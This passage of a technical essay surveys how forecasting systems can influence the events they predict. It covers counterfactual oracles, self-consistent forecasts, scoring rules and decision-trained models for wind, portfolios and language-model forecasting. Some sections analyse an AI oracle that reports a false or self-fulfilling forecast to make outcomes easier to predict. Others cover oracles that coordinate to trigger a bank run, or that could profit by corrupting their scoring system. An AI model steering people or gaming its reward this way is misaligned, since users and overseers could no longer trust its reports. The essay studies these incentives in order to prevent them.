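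| Forecast | Chance of failure if people read it | Expected score, always published | Expected score, given that it is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.640 | 0.300 |
| 97% | 97% | 0.942 | −0.788 |

If the newspaper publishes and scores every forecast, the oracle does best by reporting 97 per cent. That forecast is accurate, but only because it causes the run. It scores higher than 5 per cent because an outcome that is 97 per cent likely is easier to predict than one that is 95 per cent likely. If the newspaper scores only hidden forecasts, the bank's chance of failure is 5 per cent whatever the oracle reports, so 5 per cent is the best report.

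The hiding probability doesn't change this, because it multiplies every expected reward by the same number, but it does determine how much the oracle can learn. At 1 per cent, the newspaper scores one answer in every hundred, so an oracle that needs 1,000 scored answers must answer about 100,000 questions. Rare scoring also weakens the incentive to report honestly. Reporting 60 per cent instead of 5 per cent lowers the expected score by 0.605 when the answer is scored, but by only 0.006 when averaged over all questions. The newspaper could compensate by multiplying all scores by a hundred, but its payments would then be rare and very large.

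### Hiding the forecast as one more action

In decision-market terms, leaving the forecast unread is one more action, which the newspaper takes with probability e. This probability is fixed whatever the oracle reports, so the newspaper doesn't need to weight the scores. But the design elicits a forecast only for this action, so the oracle has no reason to reveal that publishing a forecast of 60 per cent would raise the chance of failure to 90 per cent.

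A doctor who asks such an oracle whether a patient will recover learns the chance of recovery with the treatment the doctor would have chosen without advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment works produces a useful answer only if someone really tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. The doctor could do this by tossing a coin between the drug and surgery in the hidden cases. If each treatment's forecast counts when the coin selects it, the expected reward is

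e × [½ × (expected score for the drug) + ½ × (expected score for surgery)]

and the oracle does best by being honest about both. In all other cases the doctor can simply use the treatment with the higher forecast. If the drug works half the time and surgery a quarter of the time, hiding 1 per cent of the answers means operating on one patient in 200, which costs one recovery per 800 patients.

This arrangement is a form of random choice because it gives every treatment some chance of being chosen. It scores only the random cases, where the forecast has no influence, and discards the results of the other 99 per cent. The weighted scores for decision markets use those results too.

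### Short lists of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, chooses from a short list of answers that people consider safe. People read every answer before the outcome that determines the reward, so the oracle can still influence that outcome.

Suppose the oracle can give only two answers about the bank, "it will fail" and "it will survive". Readers react to these as they would to forecasts of a 97 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, and a correct answer scores 1. "It will fail" then comes true 97 per cent of the time and "it will survive" 95 per cent of the time, so the oracle gets the higher expected score by saying the bank will fail, which starts the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this design works worst for questions where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same once people have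 heard it.

The design suits questions with no obvious correct answer. For example, to find out which research project deserves money, a funder could support the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. No one has to define "better" in advance.

Splitting a long answer between several such oracles can be unsafe. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. Two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message that neither could send alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the split only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

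### Hiding the answer only inside a model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that never has to hide an answer from real people. The oracle learns a model of the world from its records, then edits the model so that the people in it always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would best predict events in that edited world and shows this answer to its real users.

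Users therefore receive every answer, but the system gets no direct evidence about what happens when the screen is blank. If its model gave the bank a 20 per cent chance of failing when depositors read no forecast, and the true chance was 5 per cent, no result would reveal the mistake, because depositors always read an answer. Holtman notes that Armstrong and O'Rourke's method of randomly hiding answers provides the missing evidence, and so works as a kind of exploration. As a partial substitute, he suggests learning from past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that told them as little about the bank as a blank screen would.

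### A forecast for a world that the reader is not in

The most basic objection is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that people who ask a question know they will read the answer, so that premise is false. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer doesn't apply to them.

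Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If people read the prediction, the profit was 0.7 times the fixed amount plus 0.6 times the prediction. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the trained network predicts 6, and if that prediction is published, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The only prediction that would come true after publication is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

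For some purposes, it is right to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Holtman observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that lead them to prevent the predicted outcome. An engineer who asks whether a dam will break needs to know what will happen if nobody is warned, and the warning is still useful if it leads to repairs and the dam holds. But the figure of 6, which assumes that nobody reads the forecast, doesn't help an investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn.

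The gap also disappears if reading the forecast changes nothing, or changes only the choice between options that have separate forecasts. In the doctor's coin toss, for example, surgery works equally often whether or not the doctor has read the forecast, as long as the forecast affects recovery only through the treatment.

### Other oracles and unusual silences

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden. Suppose investors do this for the company that earns 6 when they see no forecast. The second oracle is rewarded only when both answers are hidden, so it reports 6. When only the first answer is hidden, as is usually the case once a second oracle is used, investors read the 6 and the company earns 7.8. The first oracle is scored on that profit, so it reports about 7.8 instead of 6. With a third oracle in reserve, it would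 report about 8.9. A long enough chain brings the first answer close to 10.5, the forecast that comes true once people read it. Holtman's version has the same weakness if the people in the model turn to another oracle when they see a blank screen.

Several oracles can also support each other's false alarms. Suppose two newspapers each publish an oracle's forecast for the bank, each independently hides 1 per cent of its oracle's forecasts, and depositors react to the higher forecast they see. If one oracle reports 96 per cent, its readers start a run even when the other's forecast is hidden. When the second oracle's forecast is hidden and scored, the bank therefore has a 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.96 chance of failing, so 96 per cent is that oracle's best report too. Likewise, if one oracle reports 5 per cent, the other's best report is 5 per cent. Each oracle's expected score is about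 0.925 if both report 96 per cent and 0.905 if both report 5 per cent, so they would both score higher by coordinating on the run.

Using a single random draw to decide whether to hide both forecasts removes this problem, because the forecasts are then scored only when nobody has read either one. But the newspapers would have to agree to this, and nobody can impose it on every oracle that depositors might consult.

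A single oracle could also coordinate its answers to successive questions if its training counts later rewards. It might publish an alarming forecast today because the resulting run would make tomorrow's hidden question easier to answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore treat each question as a separate episode, in which the oracle chooses its answer without considering rewards from later episodes.

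Hidden cases may also differ from the rest in ways that the oracle's readers overlook. If a newspaper that prints a forecast every day omits it one morning, depositors may take the omission as bad news. The oracle would then correctly report the chance of failure after an alarming omission, which might be far above 5 per cent. If editors hid only the forecasts for small, safe banks, the oracle would learn nothing about large ones. The hidden cases therefore have to be chosen at random, and a missing forecast has to look ordinary to readers. The automatic scoring system must also be secure, since an oracle that could corrupt it would gain by doing so in the hidden cases, which are the ones that are scored.

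### Forecasts that stay correct once people read them

The rival view is that a published forecast should be accurate once people have read it. Let f(p) be the chance of failure after the newspaper publishes p. A forecast is *self-consistent*, or a *fixed point*, if f(p) = p. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses self-consistency as its standard of honesty, because readers can then rely on the number. The paper adds that it would be even better if a very capable oracle did not consider how to influence the world at all.

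The bank has three self-consistent forecasts of failure, at 5, 17 and 97 per cent. The middle one is unstable, because publishing a slightly higher figure raises the chance of failure by even more. Any of the three would be accurate if published, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the one that keeps the bank open.

An ordinary proper score usually doesn't elicit a self-consistent forecast, even when there is only one. From the tangent formula, the expected score after publication is G(p) + G′(p)[f(p) − p]. At the best report between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

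p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

The left side is the forecast's error, and f′(p) is the influence of a small change in the forecast. If f′(p) isn't zero, the error is zero only where G is flat. Slightly misreporting an accurate forecast barely reduces its accuracy, but it moves the event towards an outcome that is easier to predict.

Under the quadratic score, G′(p)/G″(p) is p − ½, so the error is the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from one half. In the earlier bank example, the chance of failure was 0.4 + 0.4p, so the influence was 0.4, and the best report was 1.0. The formula gives an error of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which matches the difference between the report of 1.0 and the resulting 0.8 chance of failure.

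Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score fails in this way for some influence, even one weak enough to leave a single self-consistent forecast. If nature draws the influence at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report almost never is self-consistent, apart from reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also simulated 948 random linear influences on forecasts with five outcomes. Under the quadratic score, the average distance between the best forecast and the probabilities it led to was 0.10. (The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences.)

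### Better scores for two outcomes but not for three

The formula suggests reducing the error for yes-or-no events by choosing a curve that makes G′/G″ small everywhere. If G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, where e here is the base of natural logarithms, then G′/G″ is 1/K for every p. When the influence is at most 0.4, setting K = 40 keeps the error within 0.4/40, or one percentage point. Oesterheld and colleagues use such exponential scores to prove that the error can be made as small as one likes if the influence has a known limit.

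Such scores are impractical because the penalty for a small misreport is proportional to G″, which varies too widely across probabilities. With K = 40, the penalty is nearly 800 times as large near a probability of two-thirds as near one half, and almost 500 million times as large near three quarters as near one quarter. A model trained on this score would have very little reason to be accurate at low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

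With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the smallest error that any score can guarantee shrinks at most in proportion to the influence.

These scores also favour some self-consistent forecasts over others. The exponential curve rises throughout, so an oracle choosing between 5 and 97 per cent would choose 97 and start the run. Reversing the curve would make it choose 5. Whoever designs the score therefore chooses between the two outcomes, perhaps without realizing it.

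Training can avoid rewarding that choice by holding the outcome probabilities fixed while it adjusts the forecast. For example, engineers can fit each new forecast to the results that followed the previous one. If the newspaper starts by publishing 60 per cent, the bank fails 90 per cent of the time. The newspaper then publishes 90, observes failures 97 per cent of the time, and settles on 97. If it starts at 10 per cent, it moves to 5. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

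Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, seeks to elicit the probability before the forecast has any influence, as the counterfactual oracle does. Suppose that probability is 0.3, and publishing a forecast moves it a fifth of the way towards the forecast. Under squared error, the best report is 0.233. Adding an audit whose expected penalty is the squared difference between the report and 0.3 raises the best report only to 0.275. Chan proves that when the forecaster also receives a strictly proper score, no penalty of this general kind, however large, makes honest reporting the best strategy unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

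Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed fee minus the audit penalty. The expert's only incentive is then to avoid the penalty by reporting 0.3. This requires an auditor who is more likely to catch larger misreports, for instance by reading a bank's internal documents. Chan admits it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. Armstrong and O'Rourke's hiding event needs no auditor, because the report is checked against the outcome.

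### Forecasts for each way people might react

The newspaper could also ask for the chance that the bank fails if depositors withdraw little and the chance that it fails if they withdraw a lot. These are conditional forecasts, as in the social-distancing example from Boeken and colleagues. If a forecast affects the bank only through withdrawals, and nothing else influences both withdrawals and failure, neither chance depends on what the newspaper prints. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables affect which, the only way to guarantee a correct forecast is to condition on something that blocks the forecast's influence in this way.

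The second requirement is hard to meet. Depositors may withdraw their money partly because they have heard about bad loans, which also endanger the bank. Heavy withdrawals after a calm forecast then suggest worse loans than heavy withdrawals after an alarming one, so the correct conditional forecast depends on what the newspaper printed.

Even when the correct forecasts are fixed, ordinary scores can reward steering people towards the more predictable reaction. Boeken and colleagues give two remedies besides weighting, one of which combines payment for results with a small score for accuracy. Suppose the doctor knows that the two treatments' success rates differ by more than 0.2. He can pay the expert 1 for each recovery plus 0.2 times a strictly proper score that lies between 0 and 1. If the expert steered him to the worse treatment, the expert would gain at most 0.2 from the accuracy score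 and lose more than 0.2 in expected payment for recoveries. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof that payment can elicit only an expected value doesn't apply here, because it relies on near ties between projects and the doctor knows that the treatments aren't nearly tied.

The other remedy penalizes the forecast's error without rewarding predictability. The newspaper needs at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, perhaps from two similar banks. If it published p for both, the penalty is

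both fail: (1 − p)²

neither fails: p²

one fails: p² − p

If the forecast is p and the true chance after publication is q, the average penalty is (p − q)². In the bank-run example, this is 0.09 for a forecast of 60 per cent and zero for 5 or 97 per cent. The oracle no longer gains by starting the run, but it doesn't lose either.

### Reporting a range instead of choosing

Heitzig worries about this remaining freedom to choose. People consult an oracle to act on what it reports, so he accepts the influence and tries to remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people read it and then acted on all of it, on any part of it, or as if they had received no answer. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which Heitzig proves always exists.

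For the bank, the smallest set contains only 5 per cent, because that is the chance both with no forecast and after people read a forecast of 5 per cent. For the company with a fixed profit of 6, the corresponding range runs from 6, the profit with no forecast, to 10.5, the self-consistent profit. Ranges have this form if higher forecasts never lead to lower outcomes and reading a range never leads to an outcome outside those that its individual values would produce.

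Other sets are harder to use. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. The chance is 0.4 if she gets no forecast, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are self-consistent, meaning that each would be correct if she were given it. In his numerical version, the smallest set covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40, so it leaves out the self-consistent forecast of 0.9. A variant that includes every self-consistent forecast runs from 0.10 to 0.90, which gives the founder very little information.

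Computing either set requires knowing how people would react to answers that nobody has ever given. We can observe only the result of the answer the oracle publishes, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the results of the others.

### Keeping consequences out of training

Researchers at LawZero, an AI safety organization, aim to build a system that predicts without goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act, and that engineers can increase intelligence while limiting the other two. According to Heitzig, they suggest asking such a system only counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event would be if the system's answer were deleted.

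*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) allows questions about the effects of publishing a forecast, but keeps those effects out of training. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Engineers may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after people read its answers. Later results can be used only as ordinary data for a new training run.

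The Predictor treats publication as an action imposed from outside. If it is asked about the bank on the assumption that the newspaper publishes 60 per cent, it should answer 90 per cent. This question has a single correct answer, so the Predictor never has to choose between self-consistent forecasts. A separate program, the Scaffold, makes that choice using written rules that people can audit. It could compare the self-consistent forecasts for the bank and publish 5 per cent because doing so leads to the least harm. If no forecast is self-consistent, the Scaffold can publish one that comes as close as possible.

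Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could cause serious harm only through many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly underestimating the danger of its own answers. They prove that the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among those with similar training losses, before training favours any of them, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that fraction. They expect R to be small because coordinated errors are rare, and C to be small because no training signal rewards an answer for its consequences.

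The bound is only as strong as these two expectations, which are supported by argument, not by measurements of a trained system. Bengio and colleagues also state requirements for preparing the data but give no complete algorithm, and they leave open what happens when several Predictors interact. The bound also does not cover honest mistakes. If the data contain too little about how depositors react to forecasts, the Predictor may misjudge the effect of publishing a forecast of 5 per cent, and the Scaffold will choose based on that mistake.

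## What decision-trained predictors report in practice

Researchers have trained models on decision losses for weather, share prices and simulated robots, then compared the models' forecasts with the truth. Such forecasts can go wrong in three ways:

- *Looseness*: many reports lead to the same decision, so the loss doesn't determine which of them the model gives.
- *Misplaced error*: the model can't be accurate everywhere, and the loss determines where its errors fall.
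- *Strategic steering*: a false report changes what people do, and the model scores better as a result.

### What each training arrangement can reward

Most experiments use fixed past data. An archive of wind speeds, for example, stays the same whatever the model reports, so training can't reward a forecast for changing the outcome. The proof that decision losses are proper applies if the archive also shows the loss each action would have incurred and the training program computes the best action for the loss it uses. Even then, looseness and misplaced error can occur.

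A hospital might instead retrain a model every year on patients whom doctors treated on the model's advice. Each round of training treats the records as fixed, so it doesn't reward a forecast for the results it will cause later. But the forecasts affect which treatments appear in the records. Suppose the model correctly gives surgery a 0.25 chance of success but gives a drug 0.2 when its true chance is 0.5. Doctors operate, so the next year's records contain no results for the drug, and the error persists even though training didn't reward it. If engineers try several versions of the model and keep the one that scored best in use, they add a reward for steering doctors' decisions.

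In reinforcement learning on realised results, the model gives a report, someone acts on it, and the training algorithm makes reports that earned high rewards more likely, whether those rewards came from accuracy or influence. If the model is rewarded for accuracy on the chosen action, it can therefore learn to steer the decision, as Hudson's simulated networks did. But engineers can also run reinforcement learning on archived questions with known answers, where the model can't influence events.

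### Forecasts of wind and frost

Raeth and Ludwig tested their mixed loss on one invented task and two real ones, all with fixed data. The decision loss has weight w, as before, and the strictly proper part of the mixture is the *energy score*, a loss for models that express a forecast as a set of random samples. For a single quantity such as wind speed, the energy score is the average distance between the samples and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of samples. At each training step, a program finds the action with the lowest average cost over ten samples and computes how a small change in each sample would alter that action.

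In the invented task, outcomes cluster around 0 or 2.5, and a decision maker chooses how much protection to buy against outcomes above 1. The cluster around 2.5 contains 40 per cent of outcomes overall, but its share varies with the input. Trained on 1,600 examples with the energy score alone, the model gave this cluster too little probability. As w rose towards 0.95, the cluster's average probability approached 0.4 and the protection levels came closer to the best ones, although the probability was too high for some inputs.

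This correction is a case of misplaced error. Training on the energy score had left errors where they added heavily to the expected cost, and the decision loss reduced them. With more data there were fewer errors to correct, and at 12,800 examples the decision loss no longer lowered the cost. Computing the action from just ten samples raised the expected cost only slightly, by 2.4 per cent in the typical model trained on the energy score alone and by 1.3 per cent at w = 0.95.

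When Raeth and Ludwig removed the energy score altogether, the model still chose protection levels close to the best ones, but its samples moved to extreme values far from both clusters. This is an example of looseness, which arises here because the cost levels off well above the threshold, so samples of 2.5 and 250 lead to about the same protection. A user who only followed the recommended action would not notice the problem, but the samples would badly mislead anyone who read them as likely outcomes.

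The wind task concerns an offshore wind farm in the Norwegian part of the North Sea. Six hours ahead, the operator commits to supplying a share a of the farm's maximum output. If the farm then produces P, the operator's cost is

−a + λ × [max(0, a − P)]²

where λ sets the penalty for falling short. Turbines shut down for safety when the wind exceeds about 22 metres per second, so a missed storm is the costliest mistake. Such winds make up about 5 per cent of the observations.

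Raeth and Ludwig compared a diffusion model, which builds each sample by gradually removing random noise, at w = 0.9 and w = 0, with λ = 5 in both cases. On test cases with winds above 20 metres per second, w = 0.9 improved the energy score by 12 per cent and the decision loss by 11 per cent. Forecasts became slightly worse at wind speeds where the turbines run at full output. A small change in wind speed doesn't affect production there, so the decision loss gives almost no guidance, and the energy score has only a tenth of the weight. Averaged over all cases, the decision loss hardly changed.

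Choosing test cases by the wind that actually blew can make an exaggerated forecast look good. Suppose the true chance of a shutdown is 5 per cent every day. On shutdown days, a forecast of 50 per cent has a squared error of 0.25, while the honest forecast of 5 per cent has an error of 0.90. Over all days, the exaggerated forecast averages 0.25 and the honest one 0.05. The gains on windy days could therefore come partly from predicting storms too often. However, the diffusion model's energy score also improved over all cases when λ was 3 or 5, which exaggeration alone can't explain. When λ was 10, the score worsened at high values of w.

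A simpler model, which turns noise into a sample in one step, exaggerated wind speeds near the shutdown point when λ was 10. Raeth and Ludwig describe this as a hedge against the larger penalty. Training shifted the model's errors to the side with the smaller penalty. This isn't steering, because the wind in the archive can't respond to a forecast.

In the frost task, a decision maker in Berlin chooses a level of protection 24 hours ahead. Frost occurs in about a quarter of the winter observations, so it already has plenty of influence on the energy score. For the simpler model, mixing in the decision loss barely changed the average cost and made the energy score worse. When w was above 0.5, some forecasts collapsed into a narrow range around freezing. The diffusion model's forecasts of frosty weather were too cold to begin with, and the mixed loss didn't correct them.

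Raeth and Ludwig also test whether a model correctly predicts the cost of its own chosen action. The average absolute gap between predicted and actual cost shrank by 22 per cent on windy days, and by about 15 per cent in the frost task when a false alarm cost half as much as a missed frost. However, this measure has the same fault as the linear score. Suppose an action has a 0.3 chance of costing 1 and otherwise costs nothing. An honest prediction of 0.3 has an average gap of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while a prediction of 0 has one of 0.30. A smaller gap can therefore come from false certainty as well as from better forecasts.

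### Share-price forecasts that exaggerate the differences

Investors often choose a portfolio by *mean-variance optimisation*, which maximises the expected return minus λ times the variance of the return, where λ measures the investor's dislike of risk. Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, trained networks to predict the next day's returns for such an investor. They used data from 2010 to 2024 on the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index and on 100 large American stocks. In training, they mixed the decision loss with squared error in different proportions.

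As the decision loss got more weight, the networks increasingly overestimated the returns of stocks that entered the portfolio and underestimated those of stocks left out. With the decision loss alone, the forecasts were so far apart that Lee and colleagues couldn't fit them on the same chart as the others. When no stock could take up more than a fifth of the money, networks trained only on the decision loss always held five stocks, the fewest allowed, while networks trained on squared error held between 6.1 and 7.5 on average.

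Lee and colleagues explain this with the case of an investor who faces no limits on the portfolio. Training then moves the predicted returns in the direction

(1/2λ) × Σ⁻¹ × (actual returns − predicted returns)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the stocks' returns vary together. Multiplying by its inverse means that an error about one stock also changes the forecasts for related stocks. But this adjustment is zero only when every forecast is right, so it can't explain why exaggerated forecasts persist.

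The limits on the portfolio offer a better explanation. Suppose an investor must divide all her money between two equally risky, unrelated stocks and can't bet against either. In suitable units, she puts 75 per cent into stock A if its predicted return is 1 point higher than B's, and everything into A if it is at least 2 points higher. If the true difference is 3 points, forecasts of 3 and 30 produce the same portfolio and the same loss. The decision loss can't correct the exaggeration because the exaggeration doesn't change what the investor does.

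The way Lee and colleagues group the stocks also contributes to the pattern. A network with purely random errors would overestimate the stocks it picks, because an overestimate makes a stock more likely to be picked. Larger errors make this effect stronger. The results therefore show that decision training exaggerated the differences between stocks, but not that it favoured particular ones. Past share prices can't react to a forecast, so these biases aren't strategic steering, although Lee and colleagues call them "strategic".

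Lee and colleagues conclude that the biases are "features, not flaws", because the decision loss led to better portfolios. Their results are less consistent than this suggests. The table gives *Sharpe ratios*, which measure return per unit of risk, for two of the cases they tested.

| Training loss | Dow stocks, λ = 1 | 100 large stocks, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0.52 | 0.73 |
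| Equal mixture | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| Decision loss only | 0.76 | 1.18 |

Wang and Hasuike (2026) later found similar exaggeration with a simpler model in *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*. They trained linear predictors on SPO+, Elmachtoub and Grigas's surrogate loss, and rebalanced the portfolios monthly from 2020 to 2026. The predicted returns varied so much more than the real ones that Wang and Hasuike recommend reading them as scores for ranking stocks. The loss may simply fail to penalize the exaggeration, but SPO+ can also reward false predictions when costs are skewed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

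The decision-trained portfolios also traded heavily, replacing 96 per cent of their Dow holdings each month at the lowest level of risk aversion. Decision training was not the main reason, because the same model trained on squared error replaced 93 per cent. At that level of risk aversion, the decision-trained portfolios had lower Sharpe ratios on three sets of assets (−0.01, 0.48 and 0.06) than portfolios based on past average returns with no trained predictor (0.54, 0.65 and 0.59). Limiting the forecasts to 10 per cent in either direction, and moving only a tenth of the way to the recommended portfolio each month, cut monthly trading in Dow stocks to about 6 per cent.

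### Learning from lucky outcomes

A decision loss on past data usually compares the decision based on the model's forecast with the best decision in hindsight, which may have been best only by luck. Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2023) showed in *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* how this can distort training.

Suppose road A always takes 19 minutes, while roads B and C each take 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability, independently of each other. Road A is quickest on average, but it is the quickest road on only a quarter of days, when B and C both take 30 minutes. On the other days, the loss penalizes the model for choosing A. With unlimited records this does no harm, because A still has the lowest average loss. With few records, a flexible model may learn from coincidences, such as road B being fast on the Tuesdays in the data.

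Schutte and colleagues found that training also overweights the options with the most variable costs, because these most often look best in hindsight. They proposed three losses that replace the single observed outcome with a steadier estimate of the average, allow for errors in the estimate, or do both. These losses generally reduced regret on new data in three test problems.

Overfitting may also have added to the exaggeration that Lee and colleagues found, because they trained on the returns of single days, in which luck is usually much larger than any difference between the stocks' average returns. Raeth and Ludwig train on single outcomes too. Their energy score keeps correcting a forecast after the recommended action has stopped changing, but it doesn't remove the luck from the data. This kind of overfitting can occur even when the forecaster has no influence over events, and more data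 reduces it.

### Simulated worlds with too little randomness

Some reinforcement-learning agents plan with a learned model of their surroundings. *Value-aware* training judges this model by whether the situations it predicts are worth as much to the agent as those that actually follow. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual value-aware losses favour models with too little randomness.

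Suppose the next situation is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. An accurate model predicts 0 half the time and 10 half the time. Its prediction is wrong by 10 on half of all occasions, so its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts 5 has a squared error of 25. In general, the expected loss is

(error in the average value)² + (variance of the predicted values) + (variance of the actual values)

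and the model can reduce the middle term by hiding its uncertainty.

A constant prediction of 5 at least has the right average, but a model that can't reduce its variance without distorting the average may get both wrong. MuZero, a game-playing program, uses a loss of this type to train both its model and its estimates of what each situation is worth. In the example, training would pull the estimates for both situations towards 5, although one is worth 0 and the other 10. Voelcker and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the model of the environment is perfect.

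The correction draws several predictions from the model and subtracts the variance among them from the loss. On sets of 1,000 small random problems in which the agent's behaviour was fixed, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where events were almost certain. In harder tests, it clearly improved MuZero-style training for simulated humanoids but made less difference for simulated dogs. The uncorrected loss is improper even when the model has no influence over events, so the errors it caused are not evidence of steering.

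### Language models trained on accuracy

Engineers who reward a language model only for correct answers are using the zero-one score, which gives the model no reason to report its confidence accurately. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), adding a Brier score to this reward improves accuracy and calibration.

The choice between strictly proper scores also matters in practice. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one open language model, GPT-OSS-120B, with five scores. They used reinforcement learning on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election, and tested the models on 965 others. The events had already happened, so no forecast could affect them.

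Two of the scores come from the *beta family*. Each score in this family averages the regret of clients whose thresholds follow a particular beta distribution. Under Beta(8,8), the thresholds are mostly near 0.5, while under Beta(2,8) they are mostly lower, with an average of 0.2. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened, after sorting the forecasts into ten groups.

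| Training score | Average squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The Beta(8,8) score improved calibration least. Only about 3 in 100,000 of its thresholds lie below 0.1, so a model whose belief is 0.02 can report 0.1 with almost no penalty. Only 28.5 per cent of the test events happened, so low probabilities mattered a great deal. The score is strictly proper, but at low probabilities it penalises misreporting almost as weakly as a single client's loss does. This explanation is tentative, because the main comparison used one training run per score and the models also differed greatly in how much they wrote before answering.

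Training for too long on the same questions can also push forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns. A model that has memorised the answers gets the best possible score on them by reporting certainty, which does not help it with new questions. Stopping training early reduces the risk.

### Training on profit

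Profit is an obvious decision-based reward for a forecaster, because prediction markets sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used profit to test language models after training. In simulated trading at prices from the prediction market Polymarket, the two best models made a profit of $52 on $433 of bets and $54 on $428. Neither model was more accurate overall than the market's prices, but both found enough mispriced shares to make money.

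Profit and accuracy can rank forecasts differently. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), an event has a 0.6 chance of happening and a share costs 50 cents. A forecast of 0.45 is closer to the truth than one of 0.9, but it leads the forecaster to bet against the event and lose 10 cents per share on average. The forecast of 0.9 leads the forecaster to buy and gain 10 cents. If the forecaster always buys one share, the reward would be loose, because every forecast above 0.5 earns the same, just as every flood forecast above 0.2 led the household to buy the same protection.

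Letting the size of the bet depend on the forecast can make the reward improper. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, derive betting strategies that are sure to have a positive expected profit whenever the forecast is more accurate than the price, provided that the bets barely move prices. Under the strategy for the quadratic score, the number of shares is proportional to the gap between forecast and price. If p is the forecast, the expected profit in the example is

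4 × (p − 0.5) × (0.6 − 0.5)

which is 0.04 for the honest forecast of 0.6, 0.16 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.20 for a forecast of 1. A model trained on this profit would therefore have a reason to report certainty, as it would under the linear score. Gu and colleagues propose the strategy for turning existing forecasts into bets and do not train a model on the profits, so this incentive remains a calculation that nobody in these studies has tested.

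The incentive to exaggerate disappears if each share costs more than the last, as in Hanson's automated markets and in Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme for selling shares to an expert. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 then does best by buying shares until the price reaches 60 cents.
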